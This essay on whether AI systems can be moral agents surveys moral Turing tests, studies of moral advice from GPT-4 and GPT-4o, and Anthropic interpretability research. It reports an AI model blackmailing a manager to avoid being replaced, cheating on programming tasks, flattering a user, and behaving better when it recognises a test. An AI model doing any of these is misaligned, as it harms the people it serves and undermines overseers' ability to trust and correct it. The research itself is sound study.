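If a company told a court that its robot carer was a moral agent and should answer for its own mistakes, the court would probably start with how the robot behaves, since that is mostly how we judge people. A robot might behave well because it grasps moral reasons or because it imitates people who do, so a useful test has to find situations in which these two kinds of robot would act differently.

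### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its written conversation from a human's. Fifty years later, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version, with the conversation limited to questions of right and wrong. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance at picking it out. One attraction of the test is that it can be used without first deciding which moral theory is correct.

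People can talk well about morality and still act badly, so Allen and his colleagues also considered giving the judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had done. But the judge might then recognise the machine because it had behaved better than the person. They therefore suggested a comparative test, which the machine passes if judges find it at least as moral as the person. This test could be too easy to pass, since a machine compared with a dishonest salesman would only have to be as honest as he is.

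Passing the test would show only that these judges, with these questions, couldn't tell the machine from a person. Gudmunsen's imaginary Moral Decision Machine, which copies decisions from human history, should do very well because a person once made every decision it gives, yet Gudmunsen doesn't consider it a moral agent. Failing would show just as little, because a truthful machine would fail the original test as soon as a judge asked whether it was human, while a machine that lied might pass.

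Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that machines capable of following moral principles, "let alone understanding them", still seemed a remote prospect. His moral Turing test is much better suited to checking whether a machine follows principles than whether it understands them. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and he published a further defence in 2025 after the philosopher Diane Proudfoot had contrasted the moral test with Turing's own.

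### Believable characters

In his doctoral thesis at Bangor University, *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, Headleand (2016) asked whether people could recognise ethical behaviour just by watching it. He made videos of simulated characters who could escape from a scene or stay to help the injured. Some characters were selfish, some altruistic, and some utilitarian, which he defined as acting for the benefit of the whole group. Each character acted by combining several simple reactions to its surroundings, without thinking about consequences, and the weights on those reactions determined its type.

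Headleand made a second version of each character with "affective states", numbers that stood for moods and changed how the character reacted. In the first experiment, 51 people watched all six videos online, said which kind of ethics they were seeing, and rated how believable it was from 1 to 5. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Characters | Recognised, without moods | Recognised, with moods | Average believability, without moods | Average believability, with moods |
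|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 73% | 76% | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Altruistic | 67% | 57% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Utilitarian | 55% | 65% | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The moods made the characters more believable but, on the whole, no easier to recognise. Viewers called the characters without moods robotic, and one found them "too purposeful". The characters with moods seemed to hesitate, as people do.

The second experiment, with 78 viewers, added a group of characters that moved like a flock and had no ethical motive. Between 56% and 62% of viewers identified each kind of character correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The characters without a motive were by far the least believable, with an average rating of 1.9. But a third of viewers mistook the selfish characters for the ones without a motive, and some commented that looking after yourself isn't ethics at all.

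Headleand recruited whoever was willing to take part, so the exact percentages may not hold for other audiences. In the comments, one viewer wrote that a character "changed his mind" and abandoned someone he had gone to help. The character had no mind in that sense. It changed course because a different reaction had come to outweigh the first. Another viewer labelled selfish characters utilitarian because leaving the injured behind helped everyone else to escape. Selfish and utilitarian motives could produce the same movements, so the video would not show which motive was behind them.

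In both experiments, viewers found the selfish characters the most believable. Among the characters with an ethical motive, they found the altruistic ones the least believable, and one viewer complained that these characters didn't protect themselves. A designer who wanted only believable characters might therefore make them more selfish. Headleand calls his characters "ethical agents", meaning that they can act according to a set of moral considerations, but he leaves open whether they are moral agents.

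### Moral answers that people prefer

Language models give judges much more evidence than a video of moving figures does. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. A philosophy student wrote one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first attempt each time.

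Participants did not know at first that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students, and agreed with it more often. Their ratings for compassion did not differ reliably. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but not overwhelming. In ten comparisons, the average participant chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author about three more times than the student, and as the more virtuous author about one more time.

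The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were correct about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one with the same ten answers. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were better. However, participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues, and GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer. GPT-4 might have been easier to detect if participants had been able to question it, and harder to detect if it had been told to write like a student.

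*A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports similar results from more recent experiments in which people tried to tell whether a human or a language model had written a justification. Their accuracy was always better than chance but below 75%.

Students are not experts, so Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Dillion and colleagues argue that this shows AI can pass the comparative test.

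The comparison between GPT-4o's advice and Appiah's does show that ordinary readers like GPT-4o's advice. That is a reason to take the advice seriously, but readers can't always recognise good moral advice. If someone asks whether he may stop visiting his difficult mother, readers may prefer a gentle answer that excuses him to a correct answer that doesn't. And even if GPT-4o's advice really was better than Appiah's, that would not make it a moral agent. A villain in a novel can be believable and a book of advice can be excellent, but we don't hold either responsible for anything.

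People sometimes hold machines responsible for reasons that have little to do with what the machines are. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* explains that displays of emotion, personal opinions and confidence lead users to see a chatbot as more human. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes an experiment with about a hundred people, in which researchers encouraged one group to see an AI system as having a mind. That group gave the system somewhat more moral responsibility and the company behind it somewhat less. Both effects were small and only just statistically significant. If they are real, a company could shift some of the blame for an accident onto its robot by making the robot seem to have a mind.

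### Harder tests of behaviour

Ratings of single answers say little about whether a system is responding to moral reasons. It would be more informative to see how its answers change. Suppose an old man asks his robot carer not to tell his daughter that he has had a fall. A tester could try several things:

- A new case. He asks the robot to hide that he has started giving money to a neighbour. A system that has only memorised advice about falls will have trouble with this.
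- Irrelevant rewording. The tester changes the man's name, or tells the story in a different order. The verdict should stay the same.
- Changed facts. He fell because his daughter pushed him. The reasons for telling her have gone, and there is now a reason to tell someone else.
- Action. The robot says that it should respect his wishes. A week later he has another fall, and the tester sees what it does.
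- Counter-arguments. The tester gives the robot one good argument against its verdict and one bad one, with equal confidence. Only the good one should move it.

A test of moral judgement should both reword a dilemma and change its facts. A system that always gave the same verdict would pass the rewording part, and one that changed its verdict whenever the wording changed would pass the changed-facts part. The test should also mix the important fact with irrelevant ones, such as what a person in the dilemma had for lunch. Most written dilemmas mention only the facts that matter, so the respondent doesn't have to identify them.

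The tester has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that can be a moral question. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) collected answers to moral dilemmas from people and language models. Both tended to reject the utilitarian option, but the models were more sensitive to personal framing. Suppose a model approves of killing one person to save five by pulling a lever, but not by pushing the person with its own hands. A utilitarian will say that an irrelevant detail changed the model's answer, but many other people would draw and defend the same distinction.

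Comparing a system's verdicts with its actions avoids some of this difficulty, because the standard comes from the system itself. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the manager in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Usually it reasons that blackmail would be inappropriate and does nothing, but in 22% of runs it blackmails him. Someone who had seen only one of the other runs might have concluded that the model reliably opposed blackmail.

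We also cannot assume that a model's arguments express its own preferences. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of its answer so that it seemed to have picked the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. People can also argue for options they reject, as in school debates, but a tester who read only these arguments would get the model's preference backwards.

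A system that passed all these tests over a long period would be difficult to dismiss as merely copying other people's verdicts. It would have most of the abilities in Hills's account of moral understanding, and its behaviour would be good evidence of the regulative control that Semler requires. But Véliz's moral zombie would also pass every test, because it behaves exactly as we do. Behaviour can therefore help us distinguish a system that responds to reasons from one that only repeats verdicts, but not a system that feels from a perfect imitation of one.

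In practice, a system may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out whether it does.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model, whereas we can't look inside a colleague's head to see whether he means his apology. A model represents each piece of text it reads or writes as a long list of numbers. Sofroniew's team looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions.

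They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. The pattern for desperation is roughly:

average activity on stories about desperation − average activity on stories about all the emotions

The patterns do not depend on emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller for a bad back, the patterns change as the dose rises from safe to dangerous, although only a number in the sentence is different. To detect the same difference, the Hokkaido program would have to find bloggers who had written about that exact dose.

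The researchers tested whether the patterns affect the model's behaviour by adding them to its activity or subtracting them, which they call steering. In the blackmail scenario, adding the desperation pattern at about 5% of the activity's usual size raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. Adding the same amount of the calm pattern reduced it to zero. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed desperation and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it.

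Adding either happiness or sadness made blackmail less common, so the effects did not depend only on whether a mood was good or bad. When the researchers reduced nervousness, the model blackmailed more and expressed fewer moral doubts about it. When a user wrote that his paintings predicted disasters, the model normally disagreed politely, but with "loving" added it told him he had a gift.

Some of this influence does not show in what the model writes. When its desperation was increased, the model could cheat on a programming task while sounding composed. An emotion detector that analysed its words would have missed the desperation that caused the cheating.

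These results make it hard to argue that emotion in a chatbot is only a matter of vocabulary. They also count against the view that the model responds to moral reasons, because the reasons against blackmail were the same in every version of the scenario. However, steering is rather like drugging someone, and we would not conclude that a man had never been a moral agent just because a drug made him three times as likely to blackmail his manager. The 22% blackmail rate is more worrying because it occurred without steering.

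Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience. The patterns also differ from human emotions in two ways. The same fear pattern becomes active whether the user, a character in a story or the assistant itself is frightened. The patterns also mostly reflect what matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model might still keep track of a mood by looking back at earlier text. Stanford's Luo Lab thinks a kind of psychiatric monitoring of language models could be useful, but considers it debatable whether the models' emotional computations can teach us about those of biological brains.

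### A workspace for reportable thoughts

Other research at Anthropic concerns access consciousness rather than feeling. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems that operate separately, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these systems can use. For example, you are not usually aware of what keeps you upright, but you can think about what to cook tonight, tell someone, and change your plan if there are no eggs.

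Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which small changes to its internal activity would make it more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. They can then list the words the model is ready to produce at any moment, even if it never produces them. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

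Researchers found that a small part of a language model's activity behaves much like a workspace. The model can report what is in it, bring something into it when asked, and use its contents in reasoning and for many different tasks. Most of the model's processing takes place outside it. When they suppressed the workspace, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

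The lens also shows why testers should be careful. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace, although the model had not said it suspected a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved worse, so its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on recognising the test. In the experiment with the reversed preferences, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the workspace just as the model began to defend the option it had rejected.

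The experiment most relevant to moral agency tried to change a model's behaviour by changing only what it would say about that behaviour. The researchers interrupted a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, partway through each of ten thousand tasks and asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained it to answer with a thoughtful reflection based on Anthropic's written principles, but did not train it on the rest of the task. Afterwards the model behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace as it worked. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

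This result is better evidence than a good answer in a conversation, because it connects the moral considerations a model can state to what it then does. The considerations still came from Anthropic, so the result doesn't show moral autonomy. It also doesn't show how much the model understands. A new employee might behave better by keeping the word "integrity" in mind all day, yet be unable to say why a particular discount was unfair.

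Gurnee's team points out several differences between language models and the brain. Global workspace theory describes separate systems that compete to enter the workspace, and signals that travel back and forth between them. A language model has no clearly separate systems, and its signals pass through the layers in one direction for each word. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) notes that the research was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Most of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own models, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

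### Why this is not yet evidence of feeling

An internal state can cause behaviour associated with an emotion without anyone feeling the emotion. Arkin's guilt variable is a simple example. The model's internal pattern for desperation is far more complex and nobody designed it, but its effect on blackmail shows only that it influences what the model does, not that the model is desperate.

The way the researchers found the pattern also makes it weak evidence of feeling. They looked for whatever the model uses to represent desperate characters in stories. A novelist needs a similar representation to write about a desperate man, and can use it while feeling cheerful. The novelist's own desperation would be something beyond that representation, and the experiments don't show whether the model has anything corresponding to it.

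Access to information has the same limitation. When Claude was asked to copy out a sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge, it copied the sentence perfectly, but the bridge still appeared in its workspace, sometimes followed by the word "damn". In 40 trials of this kind with different subjects, "damn" appeared 82% of the time, compared with 30% in a version of the model not yet trained as an assistant. The lens lists words that the model is ready to say, so "damn" does not show that the model was annoyed, even though it looks very much like annoyance. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model may be monitoring its own thinking, but they have not shown that failing to suppress the thought caused the word to appear. They take no position on whether access consciousness is accompanied by experience.

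These findings could still become evidence of feeling if we had a good theory connecting the two. If a workspace is enough for consciousness, the research should make us think Claude is more likely to be conscious. The research should matter much less if consciousness requires a living body or signals that travel in loops. We can't yet use the model to settle which theory is right, because we would first have to know whether it feels anything.

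### What would persuade each side

Floridi and Sanders would need only behaviour. If the robot carer meets their three criteria and can do good or harm, they would call it a moral agent and judge from its record whether it is a good one. Evidence about its internal workings would not change this, unless researchers chose to observe it at a level where its learning was no longer visible. Howard and Muntean would also want to see stable dispositions. For them, the blackmail results count against the model having an honest character, since such a character shouldn't depend on how much desperation is present. Misselhorn wants beliefs and desires to be real parts of the machine, so internal evidence matters more to her. A representation of honesty that makes a model act more honestly is at least the right sort of evidence to look for.

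No behavioural test could satisfy Véliz by itself. A chatbot's report that it suffers would be weak evidence, for the same reason that its apologies are weak evidence of regret. She would need a theory of consciousness that we had good independent reason to believe, and evidence that the machine met the theory's conditions. Even that would establish only sentience. She would then want to know whether the machine's feelings affected its moral choices, since a robot might feel pain in its arm and still help people only because it was following instructions.

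Both kinds of evidence are most useful to Semler's account. The harder behavioural tests bear directly on her requirements for moral concepts, understanding and responsiveness to reasons, and internal research could show whether the reasons a system gives are the ones it acts on. Suppose the robot carer stops washing a patient and says it stopped because she was frightened. Researchers could remove its representation of her fear and see whether it still stopped. If it did, its explanation would probably be false. If it kept washing her, they would still have to check that it had been treating her fear as a reason to stop, and not just reacting to it as a lift door reacts to an obstruction. They could test this by seeing what it did when stopping would leave her in danger.
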